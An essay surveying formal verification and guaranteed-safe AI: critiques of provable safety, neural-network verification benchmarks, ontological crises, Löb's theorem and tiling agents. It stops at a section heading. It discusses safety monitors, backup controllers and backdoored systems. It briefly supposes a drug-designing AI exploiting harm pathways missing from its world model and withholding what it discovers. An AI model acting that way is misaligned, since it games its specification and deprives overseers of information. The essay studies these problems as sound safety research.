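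Suppose a tank must stay below 50 degrees and can warm by at most 3 degrees a minute. In a model with only two states, "below 50" and "50 or more", the tank can always pass from the first to the second within a minute, because it might already be at 49. Nobody can use that model to prove the tank safe for even one minute. If the modeller splits the lower state at 40 degrees, a tank that starts below 40 is provably safe for one minute. After that it may be in the middle state, which includes 49 degrees, so the guarantee ends there. Both models are sound, but the first is too coarse to be useful and the second is overcautious, since the 3-degree limit itself would support a guarantee of three minutes.

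### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* make the fullest cases against the newer programme. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers both.

Dickson's main example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a transistor burning out on the way. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths.

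Ammann agrees that a guarantee concerns a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound. For example, it can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact figure. She also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. This is a poor example of soundness because, as Ammann says herself, nobody certified a limit on the springs' error. The robot can also win matches despite misjudging an occasional bounce, whereas a gatekeeper that occasionally misjudges a pathogen has failed.

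Dickson also argues that the most serious dangers are too complex to model. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal for provably safe DNA synthesisers would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

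Ammann thinks a model much cruder than a simulation of the body would be enough. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as sound models usually rule out some safe cases. This is an improvement on simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. A toxin need not enter cells as a virus does, and somebody would still have to prove that the calculation never misses a match.

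Omohundro gives a simpler reply in a comment under Ammann's post. He and Tegmark intended a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Dickson's objection does not apply to this version, which needs no model of the body, but it does count against the DNA screener of Dalrymple and colleagues, which has to bound the risk of each sequence it receives. One drawback of the list is that a researcher who invents a new sequence must wait for the board to approve it.

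A model also needs data about the present state of the world, and Dickson thinks nobody will have enough. When Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data, which is plainly true for some systems. Omohundro's example was a weight on a spring, with mass m, stiffness k, speed v and displacement x. Without friction or outside forces, its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An upper limit on E therefore limits the motion for all time, even if we don't know where the weight is now. Engineers can design machines to have such simple limits. A critic in the same discussion thought it very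 unlikely that complex minds have them, and nobody gave an example of one that does.

Dickson expects that any guarantees people obtain will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough, and describes a design in which an advanced AI runs the system and a simple, cautious controller serves as a backup. The verifier checks only whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety about two steps ahead. The cautious controller takes over before that stops being possible. This suits a power grid or a cooling tank, but it does not help with actions that no controller can reverse, such as mailing a dangerous sample.

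Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and not a similar one with a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing fault. If the machine is a chatbot on a distant server, the buyer cannot inspect it at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. These would prevent someone from swapping the system after the signing, but they would not show that the factory built what the proof describes. Dickson is therefore right that the buyer also needs inspectors.

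### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software against stated properties, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper, so he can't be dismissed as an opponent of formal methods. He complains that they have not solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Instead of convincing him that an AI is safe, they now have to convince him that a world model matches the world. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

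Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down. They are right, and this is a real advantage if the list is short enough for people to read. They also claim that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to show that an AI meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure that it does. That does not follow in general. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and they had good evidence about its risks from the people who took it. The claim is more convincing for dangers that allow no trials, where people have to rely on some theory in advance.

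Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But verifying plans may be much harder than carrying one out. The AI would need to predict the results of only one plan of its own choosing, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves, using a model that people can audit.

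Moving the problem helps when the new problem is easier than the original. With the list of permitted DNA sequences, a board of experts makes the biological judgements, which such experts already do, and the machine has a rule it can follow exactly. With a chatbot, the developers would have to model everyone who might read its answers, which is no easier than the original problem. Ammann accepts this and does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people will do. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

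Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that he was frustrated by advocates talking about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that the world needs them. He admitted that the two arguments often come from different people. This is still his best point, because a guarantee for a power grid does not make a general assistant safe. He was less fair when he called runtime monitoring pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, since the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

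### The engineering record

The best evidence that proofs can be useful outside mathematics comes from ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed the main proof for the seL4 microkernel, which had about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about twenty. At that rate, a proof for a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. The researchers proved that the C code does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the processor and some low-level code were correct.

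DARPA, the American defence research agency, then tried such methods on vehicles in its HACMS programme. Its engineers rebuilt the software for an unmanned Boeing helicopter, using seL4 to keep the software's parts separate. Professional attackers then had six weeks to break in, with far more access to the helicopter's computers than a real enemy would have. They started inside a part that was not critical to flight and could not break out of it. The trial showed that skilled people found no way through in six weeks, which is a weaker result than the one Ammann credits to the programme, that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. The proofs also did not cover whether the helicopter would avoid hitting terrain. The trial does show that a proof about code can make a difference to a physical machine, though the evidence for this came from a test.

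Some verified systems have failed because their hardware didn't behave as the proof assumed. A proof about a program normally assumes that computer memory keeps whatever the program last wrote there. But memory cells now sit so close together that heavy electrical activity in one row can change the contents of the next, and attackers have learned to cause such changes on purpose. The theorem remains true, but the computer no longer behaves like the one it describes. Engineers can now add this effect to their models, but they can't add effects that nobody has discovered.

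### How large a network can anyone verify?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the inside of a neural network is hopelessly hard to reason about. He says that even a language model with a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to shape its behaviour, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees about transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and Ammann largely agrees too. Both would leave the large model unverified and check what it produces. The objection still matters wherever a network controls a machine directly or forms part of the world model.

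Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. For each problem, a tool receives a network and a property, and must prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks the organisers set in 2026, though a tool may run out of time on any of them.

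| Network | Parameters | What the tool has to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when somebody alters one pixel, several or all of them slightly |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simpler formula |
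| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |

A language model with three billion parameters would be about 40,000 times as large as the bigger of these transformers. Both transformers were made shallow and narrow so that verification tools could handle them, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. VGG-16 is much larger, but the properties to be proved concern slightly altered copies of particular photographs and do not require a proof that the network recognises a pedestrian.

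In both controller problems, a network also simulates part of the world. The taxiing controller normally steers by camera images. In an earlier study, researchers joined it to a second network that generates images of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The competition uses this combined network. A proof would cover every image the second network can generate, which may not include what a camera would capture on a wet evening. The drone's physics comes from a small network trained to imitate the equations of a drone moving in two dimensions. Such proofs are useful to an engineer, and they are the kind that Dickson describes.

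Even the arithmetic in a proof can differ from the arithmetic the computer performs. Many tools treat computer arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples because the old rules could have counted two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. They admit that cases very close to the boundary may still give different results on different software.

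Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs well before it helps with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. He fears that help with those will arrive only with superintelligence, when it is too late. Ammann hopes for AI assistants that help experts write and criticise models. She cites as evidence of progress a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems. But those problems are already written in formal language, so the rise shows progress only in proving. AI also helped with proving in the 2026 competition, where the tool that came second, Vibecheck, was mostly the work of Anthropic's Claude, directed by two researchers over two months. The tool reduced the work of proving, but people still supplied the models and the properties.

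### Must some programs escape any check?

A last version of the objection comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a certain kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI. For any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P finishes. An algorithm that recognised every harmful program could therefore tell whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in general.

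Omohundro answers that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs, because engineers can design theirs so that a proof is possible. A gatekeeper can refuse any program that comes without a valid proof certificate. This refutes the claim that guaranteed safety is impossible in principle, but it leaves open whether anyone can, in practice, prove that the programs people want are safe.

When a program acts on the world, its own code may be the easier part to prove things about. Another critic in the discussion with Omohundro imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need an accurate model of the database and of every other system the program might contact. The owners of those systems did not design them to be verified, and most would not share the code.

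## What happens to the specification when the world model is replaced?

If a new theory no longer contains the things that a goal or safety rule refers to, it can undermine that goal or rule even when its predictions are almost the same as the old theory's. Researchers in the older programme called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of objects and states that a model uses to describe the world.

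De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic or sharply defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent's utility function is defined only over states of the old model, so the agent can't compare plans until that function is translated into the new one. MIRI's hoped-for proof that every successor keeps the same goal would not help, because "the same goal" has no clear meaning across the two models.

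Designers could avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its ontology, but that would make it weak. They could also define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejected this solution because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that only maximises a signal may tamper with that signal.

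### Translating a goal between models

De Blanc's own method keeps the agent's utility function U, which is defined on the states of the old model O₀, and translates the states of the new model O₁ into those of O₀. A new state may resemble several old ones, so a map φ assigns each state s of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀ that it most resembles. The agent values s at the expected value of U under φ(s).

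Two states resemble each other if they behave alike, whatever their labels. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be each model's table of probabilities for what follows each state after action x, and A₀ and A₁ the tables for what the agent observes in each state. If the maps are good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back gives nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The reverse trip should work too. A program therefore searches for the maps that minimise

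Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit de Blanc's description in words.)

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation the program found. The final column is for an invented goal of standing in the second cell from the left.

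| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as common sense suggests. The invented goal becomes less precise in translation, because the new middle cell gets half the full value. An agent looking for the best cell would still choose cell 2, but the lost precision matters more for a safety rule. If the floor was weak under old cell 2, the translation gives even odds that it is weak under the middle cell, and someone has to inspect the floor to find out.

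De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It handles only models with finitely many states, and it assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Even in the corridor, the search settled on different translations from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs. He also suggested that designers could list many possible ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. This would protect the agent only against the changes the designers had thought of.

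### Finding the diamond

Soares and Fallenstein included a harder version of this problem in MIRI's agenda under the name "ontology identification". They chose a concrete goal instead of a vague one such as human flourishing. A system is scored by how much diamond its environment contains after it acts. Programmers can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms that each bond to four others in a repeating pattern.

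The definition is hard to apply. A very general learner may use any computer program that predicts its observations as its model of the world, and somebody then has to find the carbon atoms in that program. If the program simulates atoms, it at least contains something that represents them, but if it simulates quantum physics, it may have no single part that corresponds to an atom. De Blanc started with two models whose states a programmer could read. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to find the goal's terms inside a model that nobody wrote, and which kinds of model would allow it. They posed this as an open problem and gave no procedure.

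### A valid proof about forty pathways

The same gap can arise in guaranteed-safe AI, because people write the safety specification in the vocabulary of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define every world model over the same set S of world states, and the specification ψ applies only to models that use S. Engineers can therefore replace one such model with another, for instance to correct the speed at which the body breaks down a drug, and ψ will still apply. But if the new model needs states that S does not contain, ψ is undefined for it, just as de Blanc's utility function was undefined for the states of quantum physics.

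Suppose an AI designs medicines and a gatekeeper approves or rejects them. The world model describes 40 biological pathways, chains of reactions through which a molecule can affect the body. The specification counts a molecule as toxic if it disturbs any of the 40 beyond a set limit, and it allows at most one chance in a thousand that an approved molecule is toxic. A verifier proves that the gatekeeper meets this standard. Researchers then discover a 41st pathway, in heart muscle, and find that an approved molecule blocks it and causes heart failure in patients who take it. The proof is still correct, but it only shows that approved molecules are very unlikely to disturb the original 40 pathways beyond the set limits.

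The engineers now add the new biology to the world model. If pathway 7 turns out to be two pathways with opposite effects, the limit on disturbing it no longer has a clear meaning, and the verifier stops with an error that alerts somebody. The 41st pathway causes no error, because all 40 names in the specification still refer to something. The molecule passes again, even though the new model predicts heart failure. Re-verifying against a better model does not catch this danger unless someone also rewrites the specification.

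Drug regulators have faced a similar case. Terfenadine, a hay fever medicine, went on sale in the United States in 1985. Doctors later found that it could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, and researchers traced the effect to a potassium channel in heart muscle on which companies had not routinely tested drugs. The medicine left the American market in 1998, and regulators now expect companies to test new drugs on that channel. After patients had died, regulators in effect added a pathway to the world model and a requirement to the specification.

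### Monitors, backups and short terms

In a 2024 thesis for ARIA, which Ammann later revised, Dalrymple asks that the monitor on a running system check the safety proof's assumptions about the environment especially closely. This works well for a cooling tank. If the proof assumes that the tank warms by at most 3 degrees a minute, a thermometer will quickly show when it warms faster.

In the medicine case, the proof makes claims only about the 40 known pathways, and those claims all remain true. A monitor that checked only those claims would detect no problem while patients fell ill. One that also counted illnesses would detect the problem, but only after symptoms appeared. Suppose the molecule causes heart failure in one patient in a hundred, symptoms take two years to appear, and 10,000 people start taking it each month. By the time the first cases appear, 240,000 people have taken it,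 and about 2,400 of them are ill or will be.

If the monitor raises an alarm, a backup system takes over. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the backup has a smaller core specification and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is a good defence against ontological change, because a smaller specification has fewer terms that can go out of date. If a new kind of electric scooter appears on the roads, the main controller's model may have no category for it, but a backup that only has to stop without hitting anything solid does not need one.

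Ammann describes a version in which engineers certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. The joint certificate covers the handover to the backup, which separate proofs could miss. It still depends on a world model, and it holds only if the monitor detects trouble soon enough for the backup to act. The medicine gatekeeper has a simple backup, which is to approve nothing new. This protects future patients but doesn't help the 240,000 people who have already taken the molecule.

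Re-verification at the end of a fixed term would not catch the error either. With a one-month term, the gatekeeper would pass re-verification about two dozen times before the first patient showed symptoms, because nobody would have learned anything new about the molecule. Short terms are useful after a discovery because they limit how long an outdated proof stays in force, provided that someone checks at each renewal whether the specification still covers what scientists know.

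### Rules that outlast a theory

Perhaps the specification could use terms whose meaning new theories are unlikely to change. The medicine rule could say that an approved molecule may make no more than one patient in a thousand seriously ill. Serious illness means much the same thing however many pathways biologists recognise. Once the 41st pathway is in the world model, the verifier will reject the molecule without anyone editing the rule.

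Proving that a molecule satisfies the new rule is harder, because the verifier has to trace its effects all the way to the patient's health, while the old rule stopped at the pathways. Durable terms protect against an outdated rule, but before the discovery the new rule would have done no better than the old one, because the world model lacked the relevant biology and predicted a healthy patient.

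Even durable terms sometimes need revision. Doctors treated the permanent end of heartbeat and breathing as death until ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working. A Harvard committee proposed a brain-based criterion in 1968, and an American model law adopted one in 1981. If a specification written in 1950 had forbidden an AI to let anyone die, someone would later have had to decide whether such patients counted as dead under it.

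In a Level 4 specification, a neural network could learn from medical records to recognise a seriously ill patient, so nobody would have to define illness in logic to write the outcome rule. But the network takes the old world model's states as its input. If the new model uses different states, engineers have to retrain the network or translate the new states for it. It may also fail to recognise an illness unlike any in the records it learned from.

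Dalrymple once hoped for a more general solution. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that he wrote as davidad and has since called largely outdated, proposed finding a set of features that people can understand and that, if kept near zero, would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. He was optimistic because other researchers had begun to formalise boundaries, roughly the divisions between a living thing or a group and its surroundings. Many harms involve something forcing its way across a boundary, and that description doesn't depend on a particular theory of biology. But food and medicine also cross the body's boundary, so a rule for the gatekeeper would still have to distinguish medicine from poison.

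*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over from one world model to another. It starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal structures. Two agents might therefore agree in their predictions but explain the observations with different hidden variables. If the conditions hold, one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the other's.

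The temperature of a well-stirred tank of water illustrates the two conditions. Anyone can measure it in either half of the tank, and once they know it, further details of one half give them almost no information about the other. If another model's hidden variables also account for everything the two halves have in common, those variables must determine the temperature. A rule about temperature can therefore still apply after the theory of heat changes. The result is useful in practice because it still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

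*Natural Latents* is promising for de Blanc's thermostat, since classical and quantum physics give nearly the same predictions for a thermometer in the room. It helps much less with the medicine. A poison can damage the heart and spare the liver, so examining the liver alone may not reveal it, and "toxic" may fail the first condition. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but the old and new biology give different predictions about whether the patient will have heart failure.

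A verifier that uses several theories at once can allow for such disagreements. Each theory then needs its own definition of harm, as in de Blanc's suggestion of translating a goal into many ontologies in advance. To cover unknown pathways, modellers could include a catch-all theory in which any new molecule may be toxic through a pathway not on the list. Suppose that 2 per cent of past medicines that passed all the known checks proved toxic in an unforeseen way. The catch-all theory would then give each new molecule the same chance of being toxic, which is 20 times the permitted risk. A verifier that goes by the worst case would reject every new medicine. Those rejections would reflect real ignorance about new molecules, but they would make an AI that designs medicines useless.

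### Who rewrites the specification?

Under the older ideal of a provably friendly AI, the agent has to reinterpret its own goal when its world model is replaced. It may do so when it is already more capable than its programmers, and its successors would inherit any mistake. In guaranteed-safe AI, people or a separate process can rewrite the specification, and a gatekeeper that only checks proofs has no goal of its own that would lead it to resist the change.

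Davidad already treated this as routine work, writing that models of people's preferences would need to be "rebased" when the causal model beneath them changed. In programming, rebasing means taking edits made to one version of a file and reapplying them to another. Ammann wants similar version control for models, specifications and proofs, with a system that identifies which constraint a change violates instead of only listing differences in the text. Such a system would detect the split in pathway 7 but not the 41st pathway, which violates no existing constraint.

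Both versions of ARIA's thesis also avoid committing the programme to one ontology by calling for a meta-ontology, a common framework in which people can write many kinds of model. Engineers could then add the 41st pathway without starting again, but people would still have to decide that blocking it counts as harm.

For some systems this is ordinary maintenance. One possible application in the 2024 thesis that Ammann later revised is keeping models of the electricity network up to date as households install solar panels. In an older model where homes only draw power, a limit on how much each home draws is enough to protect the local cables. Homes with panels can also send power out, so on a sunny day they could overload a cable even if every home stays within that limit. Engineers can see the panels going up and understand what they do, so they have time to add a limit on the power sent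 out and verify the system again. The thesis favours early applications whose science is already "known in principle".

The medicine case is harder because the AI may learn about the new pathway before people do. An AI trying to design effective drugs within the limits has an incentive to use pathways missing from the world model, because side effects there don't count against it. A Friendly AI that discovered the 41st pathway would at least apply the discovery to its own goal, whether or not it interpreted that goal correctly. In guaranteed-safe AI, the discovery improves the specification only if the AI reports it or somebody finds the pathway independently.

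If an error is discovered only after it has caused harm, rewriting the specification can protect only the people not yet affected. Developers can limit the harm by restricting how many people are exposed at first. If only 1,000 patients may take the new molecule until two years have passed, the flaw that would have made 2,400 people ill affects about ten. Clinical trials limit unforeseen harm this way, but the method relies on learning from failures, which advocates of both programmes consider too dangerous for the most powerful AI. It works for a medicine because heart failure, unlike an engineered virus, does not spread from one patient to the next.

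## Must a guaranteed-safe system still trust its successors?

People can judge a rewritten specification for a gatekeeper, but MIRI's self-improving AI would have had to judge its own replacement alone. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used a theorem of logic to explain why an AI that acts only on proofs cannot do this in the obvious way. Guaranteed-safe AI avoids this problem in the simplest case, but the problem returns when an AI's output is another AI or when somebody wants to replace the checker.

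### Approving a successor one cannot predict

Suppose a DNA screener works the way MIRI imagined. The screener, A₀, fills an order only after it finds a proof in a formal theory T that filling it is safe. A formal theory is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. T might contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus axioms about biology and the laboratory. A₀ can also replace itself, and has designed a successor, A₁, that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Building A₁ is an action like any other, so A₀ first needs a proof in T that A₁ will act safely.

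A₀ cannot foresee which orders A₁ will fill, so it needs Vingean reflection, which in this case means a single proof about all of A₁'s possible actions.

A general argument seems easy to find. By reading A₁'s code, A₀ can prove in T that

A₁ fills order x only if T proves that filling x is safe.

(Here "T proves" means that a proof from T's axioms exists.) To conclude that A₁ will be safe, A₀ also needs a second statement, for every order x:

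if T proves that filling x is safe, then filling x is safe.

Anyone who trusts T will find this obvious. But it has no proof in T, except for those orders that T already proves safe.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the reason in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. His argument needs three facts, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for ordinary theories that extend it:

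- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a peculiar sentence L, roughly "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence, so that T proves L to be equivalent to □L → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
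2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, which is the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
8. □L, because the lines so far are a proof of L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Let φ be the statement "it is safe to fill this order for a deadly virus". If T proved A₀'s second statement for every order, it would prove □φ → φ for this one, and φ would follow in nine more lines. The Löbian obstacle is that any theory in which A₀ could approve A₁ by this argument would also prove that every order is safe to fill.

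### Successors that know less

A stronger theory can supply what T lacks. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An AI that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the AI uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor in this way.

Starting at infinity does not prevent the countdown. Logicians can define a theory that includes every Tₙ, but a system that uses it must choose a particular n for its successor, and the countdown then begins from that number. Higher infinities have the same problem, because every descending sequence of these numbers is finite.

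Each step down also loses some theorems. In the hydra game, Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and he always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts them in. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any single height, but not for all heights at once. It can be proved for all heights if we add the principle that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

If T₀ is strong enough for the work, the countdown could start at a trillion, and a million rewrites would use up only a millionth of it. That is a reasonable answer for a machine with a limited job. It didn't satisfy MIRI, which wanted to understand how an agent could improve itself without limit. An agent that must reason from weaker axioms in each generation is an odd model of that.

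### Partial escapes

Defining an order as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable does not solve the problem. The statement "if T proves x acceptable, then x is acceptable" follows from this definition, so T proves it for every order x. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every order is acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft presents two repairs that work technically. One uses an endless chain of theories, each including the principle that whatever the next one proves is true, so successors can move along the chain for ever without weakening. But a chain of identical links leads to a contradiction, because renumbering any proof in one theory turns it into a proof in the next. The draft avoids this by making link n conditional on n not being the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T can check this condition for any single number but is not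 strong enough to prove it for all of them, so the contradiction no longer follows. However, since a contradiction would follow if every link held, the first theory in the chain proves that some link fails, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

The other repair adds a whole number k of unspecified size to the theory. If k is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. So when a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1. People outside the system can see that k may be as large as they like, so the safety lasts for any number of steps they choose. But nobody could explain what an AI that reasoned with k would take it to mean.

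In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky wrote that the draft's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He thought anyone who couldn't solve even these simplified problems must be a long way from building a stable self-modifying AI. One reader objected that there might be ten billion equally likely models of advanced AI, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a precise failure shows researchers what a better model needs. Both had a point. As the reader might have expected, today's leading systems are neural networks that don't wait for a proof before acting, but the obstacle returns in systems that rely on proof checkers.

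### Confidence instead of proof

Later researchers mostly gave up the requirement that an agent prove its successor safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is merely very confident in its successor may therefore avoid the obstacle.

Such an agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to settle, for example that a certain 300-digit number is prime. The usual theory of probability doesn't help, because it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A common argument for that theory is that if an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it bets that are certain to lose it money. But a bookmaker with unlimited computing power could do this to anyone who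 hasn't yet worked out whether the number is prime.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published "Logical Induction", which weakens the requirement. Roughly, it requires that no betting strategy a program can carry out in reasonable time makes unlimited profits from the agent's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. An agent that meets this standard learns to be nearly certain that T yields no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, well before it could check all those proofs. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust in one's own reasoning.

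Logical induction specifies what an agent should believe but not how it should act, and Demski and colleagues describe several gaps. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. At any time it assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its future beliefs is too long to be one of those statements. Demski and colleagues have also not found a satisfactory way to combine logical induction with the decision theory they favour.

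### Agents with no reason to change

Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, has continued this research longer than almost anyone. In a paper cited in later notes as DHR25, he and his colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Tiling is close to reflective stability.

Many decision rules fail this test. Suppose a being who can predict people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays $100, but only to those who would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that acts on its latest information will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

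Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes that motive. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In Dai's first version, the agent considers one situation at a time, which causes a different problem. For example, it might have to choose a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice is red, it picks red and may earn $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself to coordinate its choices better.

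Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, provided that five assumptions hold, three of which matter most here. First, each self-modification may change only one response to one observation. Second, the agent's reward must depend on what it does, not on how its program works. Third, the agent must already value its later choice at least as highly as the best option available then, even though it does not know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This third assumption comes close to breaking the requirement that a parent cannot foresee its successor's decisions.

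The result improves on the 2013 draft because the agent weighs expected benefits, as a practical system would, and doesn't need to predict its later actions. But an agent that does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself may be indifferent, in which case it might still do so. The theorem also doesn't depend on what the agent's goals are, so a paperclip maker that satisfied the assumptions would have no strict preference for rewriting itself either.

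*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the chess assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by at most ε, its incentive to make any self-modification is also at most ε. Under further assumptions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. However, a low average is poor protection against disaster, because one bad rewrite can be enough. An agent that made a serious error only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 20 in its first million rounds and never stop making them, even though its average error would approach zero. Another version of the result requires the agent to explore its surroundings, which is hard to permit where a single experiment could be catastrophic.

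### A checker outside the AI

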